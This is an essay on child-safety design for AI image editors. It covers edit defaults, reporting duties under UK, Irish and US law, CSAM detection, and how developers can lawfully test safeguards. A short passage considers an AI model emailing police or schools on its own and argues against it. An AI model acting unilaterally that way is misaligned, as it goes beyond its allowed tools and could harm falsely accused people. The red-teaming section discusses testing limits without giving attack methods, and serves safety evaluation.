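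Some requests have no acceptable version. In OpenAI's tests of one version 2.5 model, 83.1% of the prompts for violence or gore led to a safe picture, but only 10.4% of the sexual ones did. The service blocked nearly all the rest. OpenAI doesn't report how closely the safe pictures matched the prompts.

*SafeEditor* (2025) presents a system that repairs an unsafe picture after the model has made it. That could work for a poster with too much blood, but it is the wrong method for sexual pictures of children, because the service would have to create abuse material before correcting it.

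The service should tell the user when it has changed the request. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) describes cases of "soft erasure", in which a model returned a picture but largely ignored the instruction. For example, a model asked to show an Indian woman in her fifties in a wheelchair returned her portrait almost unchanged, with no wheelchair. A parent who got this result for a disabled daughter might reasonably conclude that the service treated wheelchairs as shameful. The UN committee warns that prejudice can lead to disabled children being overprotected or excluded, and a filter could have the same effect without anyone intending it.

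A drawing is a good alternative when a realistic picture would be risky. A cartoon of a boy fighting a dragon is unlikely to be mistaken for evidence that he attacked somebody. But a drawing can still hurt him if classmates recognise him by his hair, glasses or nickname, and a sexual drawing of a child is illegal in the UK.

The service could also replace the real child with an invented one. This works for a teacher who needs a picture of any child crossing a road, but not for a grandmother who wants a picture of her grandson. It also doesn't protect the real child if the picture keeps their name or school badge. Cheng and colleagues found that rewriting prompts to avoid refusals often changed their meaning, so a service should let the user reject the substitute.

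### Sorting edits by what they change

Most photo edits people ask for are mundane. *Understanding Generative AI Capabilities in Everyday Image Editing Tasks* (2026) analyses 82,976 requests posted on Reddit between 2013 and early 2025. People and families were the subject of 38.5% of them, and family requests peaked around the winter holidays. The most common action was deleting something, often a passer-by, and more than half the requests left little room for creativity.

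People posted these requests in public for other people to carry out, so anyone with a shameful purpose would probably have gone elsewhere. The figures also don't separate children from adults. They are still good evidence of what families would lose under a ban.

The defaults below apply to non-sexual edits of a real child's photograph. The service should refuse sexual ones without exception.

| What the edit changes | Legitimate use | Possible harm | Default |
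|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the picture | Repairing a torn school portrait | Making a distant child recognisable | Allow, but don't rebuild a face that nobody could recognise |
| Background | Removing a stranger from a holiday picture | Placing the child somewhere compromising | Allow ordinary places |
| Style | Turning a boy into a cartoon astronaut | A cruel caricature | Allow, with the same limits on content as for photographs |
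| Clothing or body | Smoothing a crumpled shirt | Sexualising the child or shaming her body | Allow if she stays at least as covered and her body keeps its shape |
| What the child seems to be doing | Putting a girl on a dragon's back | False evidence of violence, or humiliation | Allow obvious fantasy; refuse realistic violence and humiliation |
| Who can recognise the child | Blurring a face for a club's website | Exposing a child whom somebody chose to hide | Allow hiding; refuse revealing |

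Many requests belong in more than one row. When a user asks to move a girl from her classroom to a beach, the model may change her clothes as well as the background unless the service prevents it. The service should apply the strictest relevant default and check the finished picture as well as the instruction.

### Old photographs and hidden faces

Reddit has a community for restoring old pictures and a larger one for general edits, with more than 1.5 million members between them. *REALEDIT* (2025) collects over 57,000 examples of real requests and their results from these communities. A default that blocked this work for every picture of a child would exclude a large share of most family albums.

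Restoring an old photo can change a child's face even when nobody means any harm. If the face has faded badly, the model has to guess at the missing detail, and the result may not look like the child. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* reports that some otherwise successful edits lightened people's skin or narrowed their noses. Those portraits were of adults, but a similar change to a child's picture would be just as unwelcome. A cautious service would repair the damage around a face and alter the face itself as little as possible.

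Sharpening should also be limited. A tool that turned a blurry figure at the back of a sports field into a clear face would undo the protection that schools get from using distant, low-resolution photographs.

Hiding a child's face is the easiest edit to allow. It helps a mother who wants to post a party photograph that includes other people's children, and even when a stranger does it, the child becomes harder to find. The service should use a blur, a plain shape or an invented face, because pasting in another real child's face would expose that child. It could also remind the user to check for names and school badges.

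Image models should not reveal hidden faces by default. A model generally can't recover what a heavy blur has removed, so it makes up a plausible face. That face may look like a different child, who could then be blamed for whatever the picture shows. If the face is accurate, it may expose a child whose family is hiding them from a violent relative. Parents rarely need this edit because they usually have the original photograph.

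The service needs to distinguish deliberate concealment from damage. A crease through a face in a print from 1962 is accidental, and repairing it goes against nobody's wishes. A sticker or blurred oval over a face shows that somebody chose to hide it. If the service can't tell whether a face was hidden or damaged, it can repair the rest of the picture and leave the face alone.

### Clothes and bodies

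A simple rule for clothing is that an edit shouldn't leave a child less covered than in the original. A parent could add a coat or change the colour of a jumper, but couldn't replace a school uniform with a swimming costume. The rule avoids treating ordinary holiday photographs as shameful. If a boy is wearing swimming trunks in the original, his father can still brighten the picture or remove a passer-by, but the service should refuse to remove a towel from round the boy's shoulders, change his pose or crop the picture to show mainly his body.

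Caution about swimwear also causes problems for adults. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one developer complained that a virtual fitting room worked for office wear and hiking clothes but often failed for beachwear and sleepwear. The complaint is reasonable for pictures of adults but much weaker for pictures of children, because a shop can show a child's swimming costume without putting a real child in it.

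Changes to a child's body are harder to classify. One person on Reddit asked for a believable tattoo on their daughter, which sounds like a family joke and would do little harm to most teenagers. A father's request to make his 12-year-old daughter look thinner is more worrying. He may mean it kindly, but she could learn from the picture that he thinks she is fat. OpenAI's *Usage policies* forbid shaming a child's body, and an edit can do that even when nothing in the request is unkind.

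Jang's objection applies here, because a refusal can also imply that something is wrong with being heavy. The service can reduce this problem by refusing to make any child look thinner or heavier, and by telling users that the rule covers every child, so that a refusal isn't a comment on the child in the picture.

### Violent and humiliating scenes

Children appear in frightening pictures for good reasons. A boy may want to be a zombie for Halloween, and a drama teacher may want a poster with a sword fight.

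When an edit shows a real child, the most useful test is whether somebody could mistake the picture for a record of something that happened. A boy with green skin and a plastic axe in his head is obviously playing. But a realistic photograph of him tied up in a cellar could frighten his parents into paying a ransom, and one of him kicking a younger child could get him excluded from school. The service should refuse to make either photograph, but it can offer a drawing if the picture is for a poster.

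A picture can humiliate a child even if everybody knows it is fake. Classmates can laugh at a picture of a girl who has wet herself in assembly without believing it happened. The service should therefore refuse to show a real child on the toilet, soiled, or begging for mercy, even as a cartoon.

No filter can detect every cruel picture. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that people might bully someone with pictures whose meaning only the target would understand. If classmates call a boy "Piglet", a sweet picture of him feeding pigs may be an insult, and the service would have no way to detect that. OpenAI also found it hard to separate bullying from self-deprecating humour. A default that prevented all such bullying would ban nearly every joke, so the service also needs a way for the boy to report the picture.

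### Where designers could reasonably differ

These graded defaults suit a service that has tested whether it can tell the different edits apart. A small company whose only tool is a classifier that detects children would do better to refuse all edits to photographs of children except those that apply evenly to the whole picture, such as changes to brightness and contrast. Its customers would lose many useful edits, but the company has no basis for promising to distinguish between edits more precisely.

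A large company could also start with a ban and relax it one kind of edit at a time, beginning with repairs and hiding faces. This follows the ICO's principle that new features should start with high protection. The company might never relax the ban, or might relax it without telling anybody. Publishing a date for reviewing the ban would help.

Services that allow edits are likely to disagree about retouching. School photographers have long removed spots, and a 14-year-old may be grateful for it. But some designers might worry that removing every blemish teaches children to dislike their faces. I would allow edits that remove temporary marks, such as spots and scratches, but not edits that change permanent features, though either position is defensible.

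Defaults are also hard to set for older teenagers. A 17-year-old who wants a new hairstyle in his own photograph has a strong claim to decide for himself, and the UN committee wants protection to take account of children's developing maturity. But the service may be unable to confirm that the picture shows him, and one rule for everyone under 18 is easier to enforce. A designer who gives more weight to teenagers' freedom could allow more changes to hair, make-up and setting but keep the limits on clothing, bodies and humiliating scenes.

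Designers may also disagree about how much to explain when the service refuses. A detailed message could help somebody probe the filter, but a short one such as "we don't make children's clothes more revealing" gives away very little. It also lets a mother know she can still ask for a different background.

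## Who should be told about a worrying request?

Refusing a request stops one picture, but the child in the photograph may still be in danger. If a man asks an image service for a sexual picture of his niece and the service refuses, he may still babysit her on Saturday. A school that learned of such a request would treat it as information about the girl's safety and pass it to the right person. An image company has to decide whether to tell anyone, whom to tell, and how certain it needs to be first.

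### How a concern moves through a school

If a teaching assistant sees some 14-year-old boys laughing at a phone, and one tells her it shows a fake nude of a girl in their class, she should tell the designated safeguarding lead at once. *Sharing nudes and semi-nudes*, a British government overview for front-line staff, sets this rule for every such incident.

It makes no difference that software made the picture. In the *Keeping children safe in education 2026 Government consultation response* (2026), the Department for Education says it considered calling these pictures "self-generated" but dropped the term because it might leave out images that somebody made or altered without the child's knowledge. The guidance now refers to "making" them, which includes making them with AI.

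The National Crime Agency tells staff they don't have to work out whether such a picture is real. The assistant mustn't ask the boys to send it to her, because staff may not download, share or save the image, even to report it. The lead decides whether anyone needs to look at it, but would break the law by copying, printing or storing it. The girl should keep any messages, usernames or links that could be evidence.

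The lead records the concern, the school's response and the outcome, then decides who else needs to be involved. Some problems need only pastoral support in school. Others call for early help, which schools often lead before a family needs social care, as Mowbray Education notes in its summary of the 2026 guidance. If the lead refers the child to the council, a social worker has one working day to decide how to respond, according to Training Express' *Actions where there are concerns about a child* (2020), an older flowchart of the process. The lead keeps watching, and refers the child again if nothing improves.

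If the picture is a fake nude, the National Crime Agency's steps also include telling the police and the app or website that hosts it. Anyone who thinks a child is in immediate danger should ring 999. The assistant does not have to decide herself whether the boys have committed a crime.

### Small concerns about adults

Schools have a separate procedure for minor concerns about their own staff. A "low-level concern" is any worry that an adult working there may have broken the school's standards, in a way that doesn't seem serious enough to refer to the police or children's services. NSPCC's *Responding to low-level concerns about staff or volunteers* gives examples such as having favourites, humiliating children and photographing them on a personal phone.

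Staff should report these worries within 24 hours, and the school writes down what happened, the context and any action it took. Although one photograph on a teacher's phone may be thoughtless, three similar notes from different colleagues could show a pattern that none of them saw. The NSPCC recommends keeping the records at least until the person they concern leaves the job. It also encourages staff to report themselves when somebody could misread what they did, which protects an innocent teacher as well as the children.

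An image company could keep a similar record of borderline requests, but its users are in a weaker position than teachers. A teacher has agreed to a code of conduct, and whoever reviews a concern about her will normally talk to her. A mother who asks for an odd edit may never learn that the company has made a note about her. So the company should keep fewer notes than a school would and delete them sooner.

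The routine applies more directly to the company's own reviewers, who can open other people's family photographs. If one of them keeps returning to pictures of the same child without a work reason, colleagues should report it, even if each viewing looks trivial.

### When does the law require a report?

The school route is based mainly on guidance. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will add a legal duty for adults in England who work or volunteer in regulated activity with children, such as teachers and sports coaches, and for people in some other roles listed in the Act. They will have to notify the police or the council when they have reason to suspect that someone may have committed a child sex offence.

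The duty is not yet in force. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to the NSPCC's *Mandatory reporting of child sexual abuse* (2026), and the government still has to publish detailed guidance. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Offences against Children* (2026) puts the start date at least 12 months after the Act became law, so April 2027 at the earliest.

Only five things count as a reason to suspect under the Act:

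- witnessing the offence
- hearing something from a child that would make a reasonable person in the same role suspect one
- hearing something from a person that suggests he or she may have committed one
- seeing or hearing a recording that seems to show one
- seeing an image that may be illegal to possess.

An image counts however it was made, so a fake nude is included. The Home Office's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) mentions only witnessing abuse and hearing about it from a child or perpetrator, which makes the duty sound narrower than it is.

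The list still leaves gaps. None of the five applies if a mother tells a teacher that boys have made a fake nude of her daughter but doesn't show the picture, or if a teacher only notices that a cheerful girl has become withdrawn. The guidance still expects the teacher to tell the safeguarding lead in both cases, so the new law will be a minimum and shouldn't replace the habit of passing on small worries.

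One report per incident is enough. A newly qualified teacher can tell the lead, who then notifies the council or police. The Act allows a delay of up to seven days if reporting at once would put a child's life or safety at risk.

Ireland's Children First Act 2015 requires certain professionals, including teachers and doctors, to tell Tusla, the state's child and family agency, when they know, believe or have reasonable grounds to suspect that a child has suffered harm or is at risk of it. The duty covers serious neglect and physical abuse as well as sexual offences, and it does not depend on a teacher seeing or hearing anything on a fixed list.

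Every American state also has a reporting law, generally with a threshold of "reasonable suspicion" or "reasonable cause to believe". In California, people in listed occupations must report, while in New Jersey everyone must. California's list includes people who develop or print photographs commercially, who must report a picture of a child in a sexual act if they come across one. The rule dates from a time when a shop assistant might be the only person outside a family to see its photographs.

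The main American law for online companies, section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, requires them to report suspected CSAM, online enticement and child sex trafficking to NCMEC, as NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* explains. The duty starts when a company has actual knowledge of the facts.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Recipient | Penalty for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, England (not yet in force) | Adults in regulated activity with children, and some other roles | One of five listed reasons to suspect a child sex offence | Police or council | Possible ban from working with children; no criminal penalty |
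| Children First Act 2015, Ireland | Listed professionals | Knowledge, belief or reasonable grounds to suspect harm or a risk of it | Tusla | No criminal penalty in this Act; possible professional consequences |
| California's reporting law, as an example of state law | People in listed occupations | Knowledge or reasonable suspicion of abuse or neglect | Police or county child welfare service | Up to six months in jail, a $1,000 fine, or both |
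| Section 2258A, US federal law | Online providers | Actual knowledge of apparent CSAM, enticement or trafficking | NCMEC | Fines of up to $1 million for a large provider's repeated, deliberate failures |

Section 2258A doesn't require companies to search for anything. If Congress made them search, courts might treat them as agents of the government, which generally needs a warrant to search. But without a duty to search, a company that never looks will seldom have anything to report, while a careful competitor has to report thousands of cases.

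The English Act requires even less of an image company. Someone who checks flagged pictures for a general image service isn't ordinarily in regulated activity with children, so under this Act they wouldn't have to report a fake nude of a pupil, though a teacher who saw the same picture would have to once the duty begins.

The Home Office left out a criminal penalty for failing to report because it feared a "chilling effect" on volunteers, who might stop coaching football if a mistake could put them in court. But anyone who deliberately obstructs a report could go to prison for up to seven years. A sensible company would make the same distinction in its own rules, treating a moderator's honest misjudgement very differently from a manager's instruction to keep quiet.

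### What image companies look for

Companies can detect abuse images most reliably when somebody has already identified them, because they can check the hash of each upload against a list. OpenAI recommends that developers use perceptual hashes, because these still match after a file is resized or compressed. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. Its analysts review each file at least three times before adding its hash to the list.

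New abuse images aren't on any list, so companies also use classifiers that estimate whether a picture is likely to be CSAM. Google offers one that ranks pictures by how urgently a person should review them. OpenAI's general moderation tool has a category for sexual content involving minors, but that category covers only text, so an app that relied on the tool alone could miss an abusive photograph with a harmless caption.

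After confirming a case, a company typically bans the account and reports the case to NCMEC. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports for January to June 2026, or about 700 a day, covering 126,226 pieces of content.

The number of offenders is unknown. OpenAI said of its figures for the first half of 2025 that it may send several reports about one user or file, and that the total includes supplements to earlier reports. The reports also cover everything OpenAI finds on its platforms, including uploads of old material, so they can't be used to count pictures its image model made.

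### Can investigators use the reports?

NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if the company has supplied enough information for the police to act on, usually user details, the imagery and a possible location. Reports with too little information, or about pictures that many people have already reported, are "informational". NCMEC counted more than 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports in 2025. The total is higher than the 21.3 million reports it received that year, so the counts presumably overlap or include older cases. A referral also doesn't show that the police followed it up, since they may have lacked the time.

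The figures on AI are much less encouraging, because most of the 1.5 million reports are unusable submissions from Amazon. NCMEC counts more than 182,000 reports about people who possessed AI-generated CSAM, made it or tried to make it. This total matches the sum of three groups in its earlier breakdown. Roughly four-fifths of these reports are about people using AI to alter existing abuse files, and ordinary school photographs probably account for a small part of the total.

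Critics of wider reporting worry that it will make urgent cases harder to find, and NCMEC's data give them some support. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports in 2025, about one in 400, because they were urgent or a child was in imminent danger. More than 10% of the technology industry's reports didn't contain enough information to show where the offence had happened. This was true of most reports from each of 12 companies that had made at least 100. The 12 included Amazon AI Services, X.AI and Invoke AI, but not OpenAI.

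American law makes the problem worse. It punishes companies that deliberately fail to report but largely protects them from lawsuits over the reports they make, so a cautious legal department will report anything doubtful.

But poor reports can improve quickly. NCMEC saw significant improvements in reports from Amazon AI Services and X.AI in early 2026. In a policy proposal that April, OpenAI called for companies to improve their reporting, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Introduces Policy Blueprint for Child Protection* (2026). The overload is therefore a strong reason to avoid sending vague reports, but it gives companies little reason not to report a man who has just tried to make a sexual picture of his niece.

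A useful report of an attempted edit would include the original photograph, the instruction, details that help trace the account, and anything the user wrote about knowing the child. It should also make clear whether the service produced a picture. School staff don't need to work out how somebody made an image, but an image company usually knows exactly what its model did, and sharing that could save the police a good deal of time.

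### Repeated requests about one child

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a girl of about 11 and asks for more revealing clothes. The service offers an ordinary outfit instead. Over the next fortnight the user makes three more requests about her, each for a different, slightly sexualised change. None of them is explicit enough to report on its own.

Earlier requests should affect how the latest one is judged. Suppose one in 200 people who make the first request means harm, and that people who mean harm are five times as likely as others to make each further request. The chance that someone means harm rises from 0.5% after the first request to about 2.5% after the second, 11% after the third and 39% after the fourth, which is well above the 17% that would have justified a suspension in the earlier example.

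These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats each request as fresh evidence. A mother who rewords the same request four times because the service keeps misunderstanding her has given it almost no new reason for suspicion. The system should count new kinds of change and ignore retries.

At this point a trained employee should review the user's whole history. If the user has written that the girl is staying with him at the weekend, the reviewer should mark the case as urgent and report it. Section 2258A permits companies to report an offence that appears planned or imminent, so they don't have to wait until an abuse image exists. If the history is a dance school's costume designs, the reviewer should close the case and delete the note after a fixed period.

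The company also has to recognise that the requests concern the same girl. It can do this fairly safely when the user uploads the same file or continues the same conversation. Comparing her face with pictures from other people's accounts would catch more cases, but I would accept missing those because the comparison would require the database of children's faces that makes face recognition so risky.

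### A pupil who targets a classmate

If a 14-year-old boy uploads a photograph of a girl, says she is in his class and asks for a nude of her, the service should refuse and send the case for review. OpenAI has committed to banning accounts that request CSAM and reporting them to NCMEC, and this presumably applies to teenagers' accounts too.

The report may take a long time to reach anybody who knows the girl. NCMEC passes it to the police where the boy seems to live, and they may contact the school. Image companies have no standard way to reach a school's safeguarding lead, and the police are better placed to check the details before contacting anyone. A company that emailed a school after reading the badge on the girl's jumper could easily pick the wrong one or reveal her situation to office staff who didn't need to know.

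The boy may need protection as well. The Department for Education's guidance on serious violence asks schools to consider both the child who suffered harm and the child who caused it, who may also be at risk. That approach makes sense here too. NSPCC's *Safeguarding, sexting and sharing nudes* points out that children can be forced or tricked into sharing pictures, and somebody could put similar pressure on a boy to make one. A blackmailer may already have pictures of the boy and be demanding others. The boy may also be copying something an adult has done to him.

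None of this makes the girl's experience less serious, and a court should be able to hold boys responsible for doing such things. But a child of 14 is easier to change than a man of 50, and the adults around him can still supervise him, get him help and keep him away from her.

The new duty to report in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* does not apply to a teacher just because a boy tells her he has made a fake nude, provided that everyone involved is a child and the others are at least 13. Parliament apparently wanted children to be able to ask for help. The duty probably does apply if he shows her the picture, because seeing an illegal image is a separate trigger. She should tell the safeguarding lead either way.

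Another exception covers consensual picture-sharing between teenagers aged 13 or over, if the adult has considered the risk of harm and is satisfied that reporting would be inappropriate. A fake nude that a boy makes of a girl without her consent can't qualify.

A police report may also lead police to the people who sold him the tool. Since 29 June 2026, another section of the Act has made it a crime to make or supply software for creating fake intimate images of people. Those who took all reasonable steps to prevent the creation of such images without consent have a defence.

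### What should the model tell him?

The refusal may be the only response the boy gets for weeks, so it should be useful. It could be as short as "I can't make this. Sexual pictures of anyone under 18 are illegal, even fake ones." The model could add that if he has already made or shared one, he should stop sharing it and tell an adult he trusts. If somebody is pressuring him, that person may be committing a crime and he can get help.

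OpenAI suggests that developers show warnings to people who attempt to find or make CSAM, and refers them to Stop It Now, which runs a confidential helpline for people worried about their own sexual thoughts or behaviour. This seems worth doing for adults too, because a warning takes almost no effort to show and some people may call the helpline.

The model shouldn't lecture the user, guess at his motives or call him a criminal. It might have misjudged his age, or a friend might have picked up his phone. It also shouldn't say it has contacted the police, because that would probably be untrue, and an adult offender who believed it might delete evidence or threaten the child.

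### A victim who asks for help

A 13-year-old girl finds a fake nude of herself in a group chat. She uploads it to a chatbot and asks whether people can tell it's fake. A classifier might not be able to distinguish her upload from an offender's. If the company bans her automatically, she loses the place where she asked for help and may conclude that she did something wrong.

The company may still have to report the picture, since it now knows about an apparent abuse image. But the reviewer can state that the user seems to be the victim, and leave her account open. The model should refuse to edit or describe the picture, tell her that she isn't to blame, and explain what she can do next.

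A child in Britain can report a sexual picture of herself through Report Remove. NCMEC's Take It Down creates a hash of a sexual picture of a child and shares the hash with participating platforms so that they can find and remove copies. In 2025 it received more than 130,000 submissions covering over 273,000 images and videos. OpenAI recommends both services to developers, who should also give a child in immediate danger contact details for the emergency services.

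The advice should match the country she is in, and the model can ask if that isn't clear. The model should also encourage her to keep the messages that came with the picture, tell an adult she trusts and avoid sending the image to anybody else, including friends who offer to pass it to a teacher.

The model shouldn't promise to keep her secret. Schools train staff not to make this promise, because a child who is promised secrecy and then visited by a social worker may never confide in anyone again. The promise would be even less honest from a model, which can't control what the company does with the upload. It can truthfully tell her that the company may have to pass on a picture like this, and that the purpose is to find whoever made it.

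Many victims will ask for help without uploading anything. A girl who types that a boy has made a picture of her should get the same advice as someone who uploads the picture, without having to prove it. If she is lying, the model will only have written a few lines of unneeded advice.

### Should the model report people itself?

A model with access to email could, in principle, write to the police or a school on its own. It would be acting on one side of a story, and a malicious user could stage a conversation to get an innocent teacher investigated. A person could do the same with a false phone call, but a call handler can ask questions, and the caller takes some risk. The model might also attach the picture, sending an abuse image to a school office where nobody may lawfully keep it.

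A model that misjudged bath-time photographs would also repeat the error with every family that used the service, whereas one nervous moderator may misjudge a few families a week.

The model is better suited to the teaching assistant's job. It can refuse, flag the conversation and give the user sound advice, while trained people decide whether to contact anyone. OpenAI advises developers to write down in advance who reviews reports, how to escalate urgent cases and who can act against an account. Someone also has to be available at all hours in case a child is in immediate danger.

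A large company can afford to have people review flagged cases. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of OpenAI's 700 or so daily reports, the work would take about 117 hours, or 15 people working eight hours each. If only one flagged case in five led to a report, reviewing every flagged case would take about 73 people. The work is distressing, so the company would need more reviewers than that and would have to support them properly.

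Pictures that match a list of known CSAM are a reasonable exception to human review before reporting. An analyst has already judged the image, and making another employee look at it adds harm for little gain in accuracy. Human review can still help the police, though. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that investigators needed a warrant to open files that Google had reported automatically and no employee had viewed.

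### Innocent families and private photographs

Human review doesn't prevent every false accusation. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the pictures, and its reviewers looked at them and saw no sign of a medical problem. The company closed his account and the police investigated him. The police cleared him, but Google didn't restore the account, according to a New York Times investigation the following year.

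False reports are hard to avoid because so few uploads are abuse images. Suppose people upload 10 million pictures a day to a service, and 100 of them are new abuse images. A classifier that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged one innocent picture in 10,000 would produce 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false alarms. If reviewers then confirmed 95% of the abusive pictures and cleared 98% of the innocent ones, the company would report about 86 real cases and 20 innocent families every day.

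Those figures are also invented, but they show why a company should treat a new picture more cautiously than a match with a list. In this example, more than nine in ten reports would be wrong without review. Before reporting anyone over a doubtful medical or bath-time picture, the reviewer should look for other evidence, such as a sexual instruction or an attempt to trade the picture. The company should offer an appeal, heard by a different person, and should normally restore the account once the police have cleared its owner.

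A more basic objection is that people shouldn't have to let a company inspect their family photographs at all. This objection is strongest when a company scans private albums that nobody asked it to open. Someone who uploads a picture for editing has already asked the model to analyse it, so checking it for abuse adds relatively little intrusion. It is more intrusive for an employee to see the picture or for the company to keep it.

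Companies can check for abuse while limiting what human reviewers see. Comparing the hash of an ordinary birthday photograph with a list of known abuse images reveals only that the photograph isn't on the list. OpenAI advises developers to reserve human review for signals that are highly reliable or very serious, and to use tools that limit unnecessary exposure to harmful material. A reviewer could also read the instruction first and open the photograph only if the wording left real doubt. For many requests, such as smoothing a crumpled shirt, nobody would need to see the child.

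## How can a developer test these protections before release?

Before releasing an image model, a developer normally does red teaming, which means getting people to try to make the model break its rules, recording how often they succeed, and fixing the weak points. This can't be done in the usual way for sexual pictures of children, because a successful attempt produces CSAM, and making it is a crime in Britain and the United States even for someone who works on safety.

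A company can directly test whether its editor repairs a school portrait without changing the child's face, refuses to unblur a face, and refuses to show a child tied up in a cellar. It can test the two refusals with pictures of invented children, so that a failure doesn't expose a real child. It can't directly test sexual edits, where failures do the most damage.

### Who may make a test picture?

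*Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) describes what developers, hotlines and police may do with CSAM, mainly under US law. AI developers can use hashes of CSAM but generally can't possess the material itself. Hotlines such as NCMEC can hold it and train detection software on it, but they can't generate any. Only the police can legally generate it to assess a model, and they might lack the money or expertise.

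A company can get outside help with its classifiers but very little with its image model. Thorn's engineers, who build detection software, rely on partners authorised to store and review CSAM, according to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025). If the software performs badly, they have to wait for a partner's feedback, which is slow but does produce a result.

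British developers can also be criminally liable for creating and possessing child abuse material, even during safety testing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025). A government memorandum published by the UK Parliament adds that developers "cannot identify when safeguards fail" or verify that a fix has worked.

### The British defence for authorised testers

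Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the government make regulations that give authorised testers a defence when they investigate whether somebody built a tool to produce illegal pictures, or whether an ordinary tool can produce them. The defence can cover making and possessing indecent images of children, and several offences involving pictures of adults.

The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until the government makes the regulations and authorises someone, which it doesn't seem to have done yet. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers.

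The government can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it, and suspend or withdraw it. The regulations can make breaking the conditions an offence. Sensible conditions would limit how many pictures testers make, who sees them and how long testers keep them. Testers should use invented faces, because editing a real child's photograph would create an abuse image of that child, whatever the purpose. Kale and colleagues warn that this work can traumatise the people who do it, which is a good reason to have software grade as many of the pictures as possible.

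The Act doesn't require anyone to test. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that Rani Govender of the NSPCC welcomed the plan but wanted testing to be mandatory. She has a point, since a company that expects bad results has little reason to apply. But if every small developer had to test, many more people would be making abuse images. Limiting the duty to large services that edit photographs would avoid much of that problem.

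A British authorisation also gives no protection under American law, so testers working in the United States would still be at risk.

### Proposals in the United States

American companies had no federal protection for such tests when Mithani wrote in September 2025, and no one in Congress seems to have introduced a bill to provide it since. Arkansas law has an exception for testing, but it doesn't protect a company from federal prosecution.

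Riana Pfefferkorn, the researcher who commented on Grok's safeguards, told Mithani that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders don't. She wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, a law that protects companies from prosecution if they meet set conditions. Because offenders might pose as safety testers, she suggests protecting only a company's employees and contractors.

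The Department of Justice could act sooner by promising not to prosecute good-faith testers, as it did for computer security researchers in 2022. But a later government could withdraw the promise, and staff who relied on it would be taking a serious risk. Private agreements with individual companies are another possibility, though Pfefferkorn doubts they would work for a whole industry.

She has also met political resistance from people who see a safe harbour as a favour to large technology companies. It would reduce those companies' legal risk somewhat, but it would also benefit children if the companies used the results to fix their models.

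A narrower bill, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, concerns training data. As Senator Cornyn describes it, the bill would give companies limited protection from liability if they follow voluntary standards for finding known CSAM in their data. That would help a company that had collected CSAM by accident, but it wouldn't let the company test what its finished model can make.

### Tests that don't produce abuse images

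According to Kale and colleagues, developers report either testing a harmless substitute or avoiding this kind of testing. Several indirect tests are possible, but a company should get legal advice before running any.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Send forbidden requests to the text check, with the image model disconnected | How often the service refuses before making anything | What the model would make from the requests that get through |
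| Try to undress clearly adult volunteers who have agreed to the test | Whether the editor will undress a real person | Whether it treats children differently |
| Ask a hotline to try the detection software on material it holds | How much abuse material the software recognises | How well it recognises the new model's own pictures |
| Test a harmless combination, such as a child wearing glasses | Whether the model can combine things it learned separately | How easily it would combine children with sexual content |

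The most useful test of an image editor is probably to ask it to undress adult volunteers in photos, because an editor that refuses to do this to anyone also protects children. If it complies, the company has found a serious fault without involving a child.

Thorn suggests the simpler rule that developers should assume a model can make sexual pictures of children if it can make pictures of children and pictures of naked adults. This is a reasonable precaution, but a developer can't learn from it how often the model would make such pictures or whether the latest safeguard helped.

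### What do developers publish?

Developers publish very little about how they test these protections for children. Kale and colleagues checked the public documents for 14 well-known image and video generators. Five, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had no model card or system card. Of the other nine, only the cards for OpenAI's two Sora video models reported evaluations on children or CSAM. Companies may test more than they publish, and Mithani suggests that some keep quiet because they fear legal trouble.

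The sample didn't include ChatGPT Images. OpenAI's September 2026 card for version 2.5 gives results for sexual content in general, based on prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. Sunburst, one of the version 2.5 models, showed the user an unsafe picture for 0.52% of the sexual prompts. Flare, another version 2.5 model, did so for 1.04%, and the older Images 2.0 did so for 2.07%.

The percentages fit a set of about 193 prompts, with one failure for Sunburst, two for Flare and four for Images 2.0. The apparent fourfold improvement from Images 2.0 to Sunburst may therefore be a difference of only three failures. With one failure in 193, the true failure rate for prompts like these could be anywhere from almost zero to about 3%.

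OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences between the models in unsafe pictures shown. Its test compares the prompts on which one model failed and the other didn't. Images 2.0 failed on four prompts. Even if the new model, Sunburst, had failed on none, the *p*-value would have been 0.125, above the usual limit of 0.05. The prompt set was therefore too small to confirm an improvement on Images 2.0.

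OpenAI doesn't say whether any of these prompts involved minors, and neither this card nor its April card for Images 2.0 gives the results of the company's extra evaluations concerning minors. A parent therefore can't tell from the 0.52% figure how well the service protects a photograph of their child.

The April card also shows that an overall score can hide weaknesses in the checks. The standard and thinking modes of Images 2.0 were about equally safe overall, but the checks missed 3.9% of the forbidden pictures made in standard mode and 12.5% of those made in thinking mode. Thinking mode made fewer forbidden pictures, but they were presumably harder to recognise.

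### What would a useful result contain?

A company could publish much more about children without printing a single prompt. The most useful results would include:

- separate figures for uploaded photographs of children and for invented children
- separate figures for sexual, violent and humiliating edits, and for attempts to reveal a hidden face
- the number of prompts and failures behind each percentage
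- how often the model tried to make a forbidden picture, and how often each check stopped it
- how often the service refused harmless edits of the same kinds of photograph
- the ages of the children whom the classifier missed, with results by sex and skin tone
- which tests used substitutes, and what the company couldn't lawfully test.

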